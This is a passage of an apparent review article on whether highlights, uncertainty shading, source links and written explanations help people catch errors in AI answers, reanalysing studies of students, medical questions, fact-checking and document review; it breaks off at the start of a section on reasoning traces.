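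Human comments can also direct attention usefully. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped reviewers find particular types of bugs that they would otherwise have overlooked. Reviewers may also search unevenly when nothing is marked. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug in a file that appeared early in the review than in one that appeared later.

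Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code themselves before they see the automated review, so that they benefit from its comments without narrowing their search. This would not save time, and it conflicts with what some developers want. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that helped on request. They generally preferred the first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

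The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) covers developers' worry that they had not examined a change closely enough after relying on an AI review, and the difficulty or slowness of verifying AI feedback. Reviewing the code before reading the AI review should protect the reviewer's own search for errors, but Tufano and colleagues did not test that order, so its effect on the number of errors found is unknown.

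## Students checking reasoning with its source facts highlighted

Most of the marks described so far flag words that may be wrong. An attribution display instead shows where a statement came from, and the reader judges whether it is right. This might suit multi-step reasoning, where a reader has to keep checking the steps against the facts in the question.

### Highlighted Chain of Thought

In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Highlighted Chain of Thought, introduced in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), adds highlights to this reasoning. The prompt contains eight worked examples and instructions to repeat the question with numbered tags around the facts needed to answer it, then write an answer with matching tags around the phrases that use those facts. Software then turns each number into a colour, so that a distance in the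 question has the same colour as that distance in the calculation.

The model writes these links as part of its text. Unlike a removal test, the method doesn't measure whether a marked fact influenced the step it is linked to, so the links can be plausible without being faithful.

Writing the tags made the models 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on average for most types of task, but this is weak evidence that the individual links are right. When the researchers moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases, accuracy fell by 2.1 points but was still 1.2 points higher than without tags.

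### What the students caught

Nguyen and colleagues had 63 university students judge ten answers each. The researchers chose 30 right and 30 wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and the same number of each to reading-comprehension questions. Some students saw the highlights, while others saw the same text with the tags removed. Students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or look anything up.

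The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 47.3 | 62.4 |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Correct decisions, if half the answers are wrong | 69.7% | 75.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Students with highlights worked about 25% faster than students without highlights, but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28%. Their higher c shows that they leaned further toward accepting answers. They also seem to have been slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

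The evidence that the highlights made students worse at catching errors is stronger than the evidence that they helped students recognise right answers. The paper gives a spread for each average. If these are standard deviations between students, and the two groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for the fall in error detection is roughly 4 to 30 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, the interval for right answers runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 18, so the highlights may not have helped there at all.

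The scoring may have exaggerated the harm. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgment that the answer was wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones, the same pattern as in the results. But this rule could explain the whole difference in detection only if timeouts on wrong answers were at least 17 percentage points more common without highlights. The researchers do not report how many timeouts there were.

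### Whether the highlights help in practice

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still improve people's overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. If p is the share of answers that are right, the study's results imply:

accuracy with highlights = 0.845p + 0.548(1 − p)

accuracy without highlights = 0.788p + 0.722(1 − p)

Students would be equally accurate with and without highlights if the model were right about 75% of the time. Above that, students with highlights would make more correct decisions. At 90%, their accuracy would be 81.5%, compared with 78.2% without highlights.

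However, this calculation treats a missed error as no worse than a false alarm. The next table shows how the number of each would change over 1,000 answers. The last column gives the break-even number of false alarms. If one missed error is worse than that many false alarms, the highlights do more harm than good, leaving aside the time they save.

| Model is right | Extra errors missed with highlights | False alarms avoided | Break-even cost of a missed error |
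|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 43 | 42 | 1 false alarm |
| 90% of the time | 17 | 51 | 2.9 false alarms |
| 99% of the time | 2 | 56 | 32 false alarms |

If 90% of the 1,000 answers are correct, 100 are wrong, and students would accept about 45 of those with highlights and 28 without. Highlights would save them about four hours in total, or a quarter of an hour for each extra error they missed. That could be a good trade-off for homework answers, where a false alarm wastes time and a missed error does little damage, but it would be a bad one for drug doses.

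Accepting every answer unread would give 90% overall accuracy, higher than either group achieved. Reviewing with highlights gives higher overall accuracy than either reviewing without them or accepting every answer unread only when the model is right about 75 to 78% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate an average gain of 3.3 percentage points in people's accuracy across 17 sets of questions. Part of this gain comes from the model making fewer mistakes when it writes tags, which is a real benefit but does not depend on showing the tags to anyone. On four sets of arithmetic problems, tagging raised the models' average accuracy from 87.5% to 90.2%. If students' detection rates stayed the same, the number of errors they accepted per 1,000 answers would be:

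- 35 with ordinary reasoning
- 44 with tagged reasoning and visible highlights
- 27 with tagged reasoning and the highlights hidden

On these figures, the best option would be to have the model write the tags and then remove them before anyone reads the answer. The models date from 2024, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such problems, so the remaining errors would probably be harder to spot.

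Detection rates may fall when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. Making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30 or 40%, mainly because people become less willing to report a target. The shift is usually stronger when people learn after each decision whether they were right, and some experiments without this feedback found no clear shift.

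Suppose errors were rare, and this made both groups of students more willing to accept answers, raising c by 0.5 without changing d′. Highlights would then improve overall accuracy only if the model were right more than about 85% of the time, instead of 75%. The 0.5 is made up, but the example shows that the break-even point depends on how often reviewers expect errors.

### Correct facts in wrong reasoning

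Some of the wrong answers that students accepted suggest why the highlights did not help. In one arithmetic problem, a fog bank takes 241 minutes to cover each 5 miles of a city 85 miles wide. The model correctly chose to multiply 241 by 17, but got 4,100 instead of 4,097. A highlight can show that 241 came from the question, but not that the multiplication was wrong.

In another, Arash has 90 toward a festival that costs 420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model calculated the club's share as 84 but didn't subtract it, so it answered that Arash still needed 330 instead of 246. The highlighted facts were correct, and the error was a missing step, so there was no wrong number to mark.

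A third answer left out a fact. A football report described three field goals by the same kicker in the fourth quarter, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". To catch the error, a student had to search the unhighlighted part of the report. Like the translators who overlooked an unmarked addition, students may have assumed that the unmarked text did not matter.

These are selected examples, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often students accepted the same answers without highlights. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning can also persuade people without highlights. The colours may have added to this effect by making the answer look as if someone had already checked it against the question.

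### When links lead readers to the error

Links are more useful when the error is a mismatch between the text and its source. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested this with GPT-4 summaries of medical notes. When a reader pointed at a phrase in the summary, the display highlighted the corresponding passage in the note. One summary mentioned additional tests to monitor blood pressure, but in the linked passage, the patient's hypertension was stable and the recommendation was to continue the current treatment.

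Twenty people answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real errors of this kind. They answered 70% correctly with the links and 12.5% without. On summaries that doctors had verified, they answered 90% correctly with the links and 75% without. The second difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests the links did not help just by making readers distrust every summary.

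GPT-4 wrote these links too, and they did not necessarily reflect how it had produced the summary. Doctors checked 159 of them and found 129 completely correct. The links could still help because they placed the evidence against a claim next to the claim. In the fog-bank problem, the link from 241 only leads to the same number in the question.

The study had only 40 answers in each condition, and the researchers designed the questions to depend on the errors. Participants also had to answer questions about the notes, which gave them a reason to read the source. Students judging a finished answer can accept it without reading the source.

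A program can make links more reliable by inserting the facts itself. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model writes a reference to a field in a table, such as a basketball team's score, and software fills in the value, so the displayed number always comes from that field. The references pointed to the right field more than 99% of the time, and people verified the text about 20% faster. But the model can still choose a wrong word to describe a correct number, so a reader has to check the sentence as well as the link.

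### Colours combined with one step at a time

In a later experiment, students found errors more often with a display that combined colours with other aids, and they took no longer. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 125 students who checked solutions to school mathematics problems without a time limit. One display gave each variable its own colour wherever it appeared, summarised the problem in a side panel and revealed the reasoning one step at a time. Students using it judged 80.6% of the solutions correctly, while those reading plain text judged 73.5% correctly. Students using a diagram of the steps, which also had the colours, did best at 85.6%.

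These figures are a poor measure of sensitivity because nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error. A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, better than the average for any display. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, which they accepted to keep the test short.

Students also had to name the faulty step, which is harder to get right by simply rejecting every solution. They named it correctly 79.3% of the time with the coloured step-by-step display and 66.1% with plain text. This gain of 13 points is larger than the gain in judging solutions, so students probably did understand the errors better. These results need some caution because the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time, which is almost certainly a mistake. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the colours from the effects of the summary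 and the step-by-step presentation.

### Highlighting evidence or supplying it

Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, came closer to testing what highlighting adds to evidence. They recruited 100 people online and analysed the responses of 95. Each person judged seven right and three wrong answers from a question-answering model, knowing that the model was right 70% of the time.

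Every question required two facts, but the passage shown with the answer contained only one. One question asked which non-Swedish actress had starred in *The Light Between Oceans*, and the model answered Alicia Vikander. The passage confirmed that Vikander was in the film but did not mention that she is Swedish. One group of participants saw only the passage shown with the answer, a second also saw a background passage with the missing fact, and a third saw both passages with the important sentences highlighted. A fourth group saw background passages that were sometimes irrelevant.

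| | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence in wrong judgments (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No background | 61% | 3.55 |
| Background | 47% | 3.89 |
| Background with highlights | 46% | 3.86 |

The background helped people reject wrong answers, and they accepted about 88% of the right ones with or without it, so their sensitivity rose from a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.25. Adding highlights made almost no further difference, even though human annotators had chosen the highlighted sentences as the ones needed to answer the question. So a better system for selecting sentences probably would not have helped much.

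The experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the highlights because each group had only about 24 people and each person saw only three wrong answers. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the highlights could have raised or lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by about 14 percentage points.

The relevance of the background mattered more. In the fourth group, people accepted 93% of right answers when the background was relevant, but 74% when it was on the same topic but did not help answer the question. The unhelpful background seems to have made them doubt correct answers without helping them find wrong ones.

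Relevant background also made people more confident when they were wrong, and the highlights did not correct this. Goyal and colleagues call the increase significant, but it is less certain than that suggests, because its p-value of 0.03 misses the 0.01 threshold they set to allow for multiple tests. People who saw the background still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, even though it contained the fact they needed to reject each one.

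## Medical answers with uncertainty shown for each word

People with links and a search engine can look for evidence themselves. Showing them the model's uncertainty might encourage them to do this, or it might discourage them if they assume the display means the answer has already been checked.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a university degree and none with a medical job. Each person answered eight hard yes/no questions, such as whether spironolactone is a drug approved by the FDA, the American regulator, for treating acne. Alongside each question they saw an answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with links and a Google search panel. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The researchers generated the answers in advance, so everyone saw the same claims, but each group of 48 people saw a different display:

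- No uncertainty.
- Uncertainty per word, using the red shading described at the start, which comes from generation probabilities.
- Uncertainty per reasoning step. A diagram connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with a percentage based on the model's own estimate.
- Uncertainty per answer. A red bar showed a single percentage that the model had estimated for the whole answer.

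### More agreement without better accuracy

The first four rows of the table give the paper's model estimates, which adjust for differences between people and questions. The last two rows are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| | No uncertainty | Per word | Per step | Per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
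| Wrong answers accepted | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Correct decisions | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

People who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the AI significantly more often than people who saw none, but they were no more accurate. They accepted about 6 percentage points more of both the right answers and the wrong ones, and because half the answers were wrong, these changes cancelled out. Their sensitivity was about the same, but they leaned further toward accepting answers (higher c).

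The study found no significant interaction between the display and whether the AI was right, so it gives no evidence that the shading affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently. One would expect this result if the shading had mainly changed response bias. Overall agreement rose significantly, but the study did not establish a rise for wrong answers alone.

The paper also has a table of unadjusted rates, where the difference for wrong answers is larger. People accepted 58.3% of them with word-level uncertainty and 47.2% without. Most of the confidence intervals there are slightly too narrow for the 192 decisions behind each rate (48 people and four questions), so the table may include people whom the main analysis left out. The unadjusted rates lead to the same conclusion, since d′ is 0.97 with the shading and 0.99 without it, and c is again higher with it.

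The agreement result barely reached statistical significance. The researchers compared three displays with the baseline on about ten measures, so one or two differences would probably look significant by chance. Another experiment would need to replicate the result before designers could rely on it.

If the effect is real, accuracy could still rise when most answers are right, as with the students' highlights. Given the same acceptance rates and an AI that was right 90% of the time, showing word-level uncertainty would raise accuracy from 79% to 84%, but people would accept 57 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 52.

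Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people. The spironolactone answer shows how this could happen. It wrongly claims that the drug is approved for acne, and supports this with plausible background about hormones and oil production in the skin. A display could correctly leave that background unmarked, so the reader would see a wrong answer with few marks.

Some participants called the shading an "attention guide" that helped them find what to verify, while others called it "visual noise". One said they wanted to double-check when many words were red.

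### Links and web searches

The step-by-step diagram made people less likely to check answers elsewhere. People who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who were shown no uncertainty. They also clicked fewer links and more often reported basing their final answer on the AI's answer (74.3% compared with 67.5%). One participant said they had not verified the answers because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

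The size of the drop in link clicks is unclear. The paper reports that people clicked links on 31.8% of questions with the diagram and 55.7% without it. But one interval in its table reaches 103%, which is impossible for a share of questions, so some of the figures are probably click counts instead. The paper also reports rates with the diagram of 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which cannot average to 31.8%.

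Less checking did not measurably reduce accuracy. One possible reason is that people with the diagram chose better when to search, since they searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. Another is that checking did not help much. Some links were broken or irrelevant, and one participant who reported carefully verifying the answers by web search got only half of them right.

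People shown word-level uncertainty did not check the AI's answers significantly more or less than the baseline group. The shading also did not seem to direct their checks to the wrong answers. In the unadjusted figures, they searched on 37% of the questions the AI got wrong and 35% of those it got right.

Readers could easily have caught some errors. The source list for the spironolactone answer included a page titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Off-label means that the regulator has not approved the drug for that purpose, so the title alone contradicted the answer. Shading based on generation probabilities could not point a reader to this contradiction.

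### Confidence in their own answers

The diagram and the single percentage both lowered people's confidence in their own answers. On a five-point scale, confidence averaged 4.25 with no uncertainty shown, 4.09 with a percentage for the whole answer and 3.96 with the diagram. People who saw word-level uncertainty agreed with the AI more often, and their average confidence of 4.16 was not significantly different from that of people with no display.

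Lower confidence is useful only if it occurs mainly when there is a mistake. In the unadjusted figures, the diagram lowered confidence by 0.43 points when the AI was right and 0.27 when it was wrong, so it gave people little help in recognising a wrong answer. These figures are grouped by whether the AI was right rather than whether the person was, so they don't show how well people's confidence matched their own accuracy.

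Confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the groups. The group with the diagram had the lowest confidence in the main analysis (3.44) but the highest in a later exploratory one (3.52). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram made people trust the AI more by making its reasoning clear, but this fits only the exploratory result.

### Four displays that differ in more than detail

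The study was designed to compare levels of detail, but the displays also differed in how they calculated uncertainty and how they looked. The word-level display used generation probabilities and a heat map, while the other two used the model's own estimates. The diagram also laid out arguments for and against each answer, which may explain why people felt less need to search. A percentage attached to each sentence of ordinary text might have had a different effect.

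Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail has its own methods, and that using one method for all of them would have produced unrealistic displays. They also reviewed the displays by hand to remove obvious conflicts between them. The study is therefore a reasonable comparison of three displays that a company might build, but it can't separate the effect of marking words on agreement from the effect of the method used to mark them.

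The uncertainty was also sometimes higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. It was 42% for the model's wrong answer that blood clots in deep veins are a common side effect of Ocella, a contraceptive pill. It was 52% for the correct answer that uveitis, an eye inflammation, is a common symptom of ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis. The researchers did not calibrate the uncertainty because they wanted to test signals like those that current tools might show.

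Poor estimates don't fully explain the result, though. The other three wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75% and 55%, and two of the right ones had 21% and 7%, so uncertainty was mostly higher for the wrong answers. The people who saw these percentages still accepted over half of the wrong answers. They may not have known how to act on a figure such as 55%, and some complained that they could not tell where the figures came from.

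### Marked numbers in a search tool

Colour marks worked much better in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), which reports two randomised experiments. Participants chose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The first experiment had no marks and compared a language model with an ordinary search engine. Among its 90 participants, those using the model took about half as long. But on one pair of cars, the model tended to report the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down, and only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

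In the second experiment, 120 people used a language model for three such choices. One group saw no highlighting, a second saw red behind measurements with a generation probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw green behind the other measurements. The first two choices were easy for the model, but it tended to get the third wrong.

| Third choice | No marks | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
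| Correct decisions | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average number of queries | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The query counts come from an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). They suggest the marks worked by making people check. Among people who first asked the model for the full comparison, those with marks followed up in 5 of 24 cases on the second choice, where the answer was usually right, and in 15 of 31 on the third, where it was often wrong. Without marks, only 2 of 19 followed up on either choice. Accuracy on the easy choices was high in every group, so the marks did not seem to make people reject good answers.

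This is strong evidence that marks can reduce overreliance, but the researchers made the signal much better than usual. They gave the model the correct measurements for all queries except the first one on the third choice, so red marks tended to appear on real errors and green marks on correct figures. These marks resemble the oracle highlights in the translation studies, and the result shows little about how people would respond to frequent false marks or confident errors.

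The arrangement also made checking unusually effective. A person who doubted a red number could ask again, and this time the model would have the correct figures. People in the medical study had to find and understand a reliable page, which could take much longer and still leave them with the wrong answer.

The marks were also easier to interpret in the study by Spatharioti and colleagues, which coloured only measurements. Each person's choice depended directly on those numbers. In the medical answers, any word could be red, including words that had no bearing on whether the answer was yes or no. Readers can look up a doubtful measurement, but they often have nothing specific to look up when the doubtful word is an adjective.

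Even under these conditions, more than 40% of people who saw the marks chose the wrong car. Each person also made only one hard choice, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep checking red numbers after weeks of using the tool.

### Marks that made people more sceptical

Marking uncertain words does not always increase agreement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One of the four groups saw the advice with words shaded by generation probability, pink below about 61% and stronger red below about 37%, while another saw it without shading.

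When the advice was wrong and differed from their first answer, people rejected it 62% of the time with the shading and 44% without. But they also followed good advice less often with the shading, 52% of the time compared with 66%, although this difference was not statistically significant. Calculated from these rates, d′ rises only from 0.26 to 0.36, while c falls from 0.28 to −0.13. The shading again seems to have changed people's willingness to accept an answer more than their ability to judge it, but here it made them more sceptical.

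One likely reason the result went in the opposite direction is that people in this experiment had already committed to an answer, so doubt about the advice gave them a reason to keep their own. Few people given the medical questions would have had their own answer to keep. This explanation is uncertain because the tasks and the shading also differed.

The researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the shading could not improve decisions by prompting people to search for more information. People who saw the shading also became more confident after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people without the shading did.

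A warning about a whole answer may encourage useful doubt even if no individual words are marked. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied 404 people answering eight medical questions, a design that Villavicencio and colleagues adapted. They added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to half of the AI's answers. People who saw these first-person phrases agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

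Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would include a phrase, so the phrases gave no information about where the errors were. Half the answers were right, so people would not have become more accurate by rejecting more right and wrong answers at the same rate. They probably thought harder or made better use of other sources. The percentage shown for each answer in the later study did not improve accuracy, even though it gave some information about which answers were wrong.

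### Deciding what to check

Marking a word as uncertain doesn't tell the reader what is doubtful about it or how to check it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything that seemed uncertain in long AI answers. The participants marked single words, but also whole sentences, paragraphs and conflicts between statements. One noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. Each date might look plausible on its own, so a score for each word could miss the contradiction.

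The researchers built U-Lens in response. It groups uncertain text into items to inspect, ranks them, explains the concern and suggests what to do. In a test with 18 people who had limited time or effort for checking, U-Lens made verification more efficient than a display of confidence cues did, and it lowered their workload. The test did not compare either aid with plain text. U-Lens also combines several kinds of help, and the ranking alone might account for much of the gain when people cannot check everything.

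## Fact-checkers given explanations, evidence or both sides

A written explanation can include what is wrong with a word, which colouring the word can't show, but it can also be a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Fact-checking experiments are a good way to compare these effects because researchers know which claims are true and can show people the AI's explanation, the evidence behind it, or both.

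### Passages compared with an explanation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged 20 claims as true or false. Half the claims were true, and all came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool other people. There were five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. The third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on the same paragraphs. The fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

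ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged a claim correctly. The overall figures for the last two groups are calculated from the other columns.

| | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
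| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Opposing explanations | 69% | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People given the explanation were as accurate overall as people given the passages, and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Those claims were harder for everyone, though people reading the passages still judged 54% of them correctly.

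People given both the explanation and the passages had the highest overall accuracy, but it was not significantly higher than with the passages alone. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people with both did worse than people with only the passages (43% compared with 54%). Each percentage is based on roughly 70 decisions, so the difference could be due to chance.

The passages made people more confident, including when they were wrong. In every group that had help, average confidence in wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale, and it was higher with the passages than with explanations alone. Goyal and colleagues had also found that background evidence made people more confident in their mistakes.

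When people who saw only the explanation rejected a wrong one, it was most often because they noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, one claim said in flowery language that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

### Marked articles and written explanations for lay readers and journalists

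Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, tested marked words and written explanations in the same experiment, with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Participants rated how truthful eight news articles were, then saw a simulated AI system's rating and rated them again. The AI was right about six articles and wrong about two. There were three versions of the display:

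- The AI's rating alone.
- The rating with highlights in the article. Yellow marked statements that bore on its truthfulness, and cyan marked emotional language. This version also showed how difficult the article was to read.
- The rating with a written explanation.

The researchers added the highlights by hand and took the explanations from human fact-checkers, so both were better than a real system would probably produce.

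Across all three versions, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82% after they saw the AI's rating, while journalists' accuracy barely changed (88% and 89%). Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers when both saw highlights, but not when both saw written explanations. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to expert level. However, these tests compare journalists with crowdworkers within each version, with only 8 to 10 journalists per version, so they do not show that written explanations worked better than highlights or that either improved on the rating alone.

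Both displays significantly increased crowdworkers' trust in the AI and how useful they found the explanations. On the two articles the AI had rated wrongly, crowdworkers and journalists became less accurate after seeing its rating, though journalists followed it less. The paper attributes overreliance to the written explanations in particular, but its detailed comparisons for these articles pool the three versions.

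*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) describes the same experiment. Both papers report 600 recruits and 167 exclusions, and several of their test statistics are identical, so their results count only once. *Beyond Transparency* adds that accuracy varied more between people who saw written explanations, even though their median accuracy was higher. It also warns that explanations can cause overconfidence, based on people's trust in the AI and their willingness to follow its wrong ratings. Neither paper reports how confident people were in their own ratings.

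### Sources that people can open

A citation lets readers check an answer, but it may also make the answer look reliable to readers who never open it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of sources and explanations in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

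| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73% | 32% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources helped them accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. But when answers came with both, people rejected hardly any more wrong answers than when they came with neither, and were more confident than in any other condition.

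Rejection rates were low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. The AI's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed, and people accepted more than two-thirds of those answers even when given sources. The results may differ for questions on which people don't already hold a false belief.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and people clicked at least one link on only 26% of the answers that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so this difference may partly reflect who was more careful. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links an AI provides.

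People also rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself (30% of the time, compared with 17% when it did not). Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers did not plant these contradictions, so differences between the questions could also explain the gap.

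In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on eight claims, half of them wrong, with the AI's certainty as a percentage. They could open two evidence documents beside each claim without leaving the page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which named the parts of the evidence that agreed or conflicted. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

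| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Participants who opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reports the same experiment, also tests wrong verdicts separately and finds no significant difference (p = 0.31). Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the table, was about 1 in all three groups, so explaining the uncertainty did not noticeably help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

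Explanations reduced how much evidence people opened, but only three of the 208 people never opened a document. Opening the evidence may be why the explanations did not increase overreliance here, although they did in the study by Kim and colleagues. But having evidence on the page does not always prevent overreliance. ChatGPT's wrong explanations seemed to mislead people even when they also had Wikipedia passages. Those people had ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each, which may have made it more tempting to rely on the explanation.

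Warren and colleagues also made it easy to reject a verdict. Participants could ask for more research without deciding whether the AI was wrong, and doing so had no downside for them. The low rate of overreliance may therefore partly reflect caution that people would not have time for in a job with hundreds of claims to check.

### A whole document, three passages or an explanation

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to document review. An AI had answered questions by extracting details from three news articles about wildlife research, such as a study's location or main finding. The 162 participants were split equally into three groups, and each person judged 15 of these answers. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article as a PDF, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the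 question and answer, and the third had only a language model's explanation.

The rates for right and wrong answers, and the two measures below them, are calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy figures, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct decisions | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
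| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 90.9% | 84.1% | 98.1% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 73.7% | 80.7% | 40.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given the explanation missed about 60% of the errors, compared with 26% for people given the whole article and 19% for people given the passages. The explanation group was only slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (sensitivity). The explanation mainly made people much more willing to accept an answer, and they were as confident as the other groups.

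The passages worked well for simple details such as a location. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article did significantly better than people with the explanation. They also did somewhat better than people with the passages, but that difference was not significant. A few paragraphs may leave out something a reader needs to check a summary.

This was a harsh test of explanations. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. But they told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants who believed this had good reason to trust the explanation. A model that actually checked each answer might mislead people less often, but its mistakes would probably still persuade them.

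*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures whether a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes them agree. It found that improving justifications on this measure required adding outside information suited to the subject. That fits the experiments above, in which people did better when they had something to compare the answer with.

### Reasoning traces as persuasion

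Some models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and many products show users this trace or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested whether traces help people judge answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. High-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

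Each of the five groups had 25 people. The rejection rates and the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance figures.

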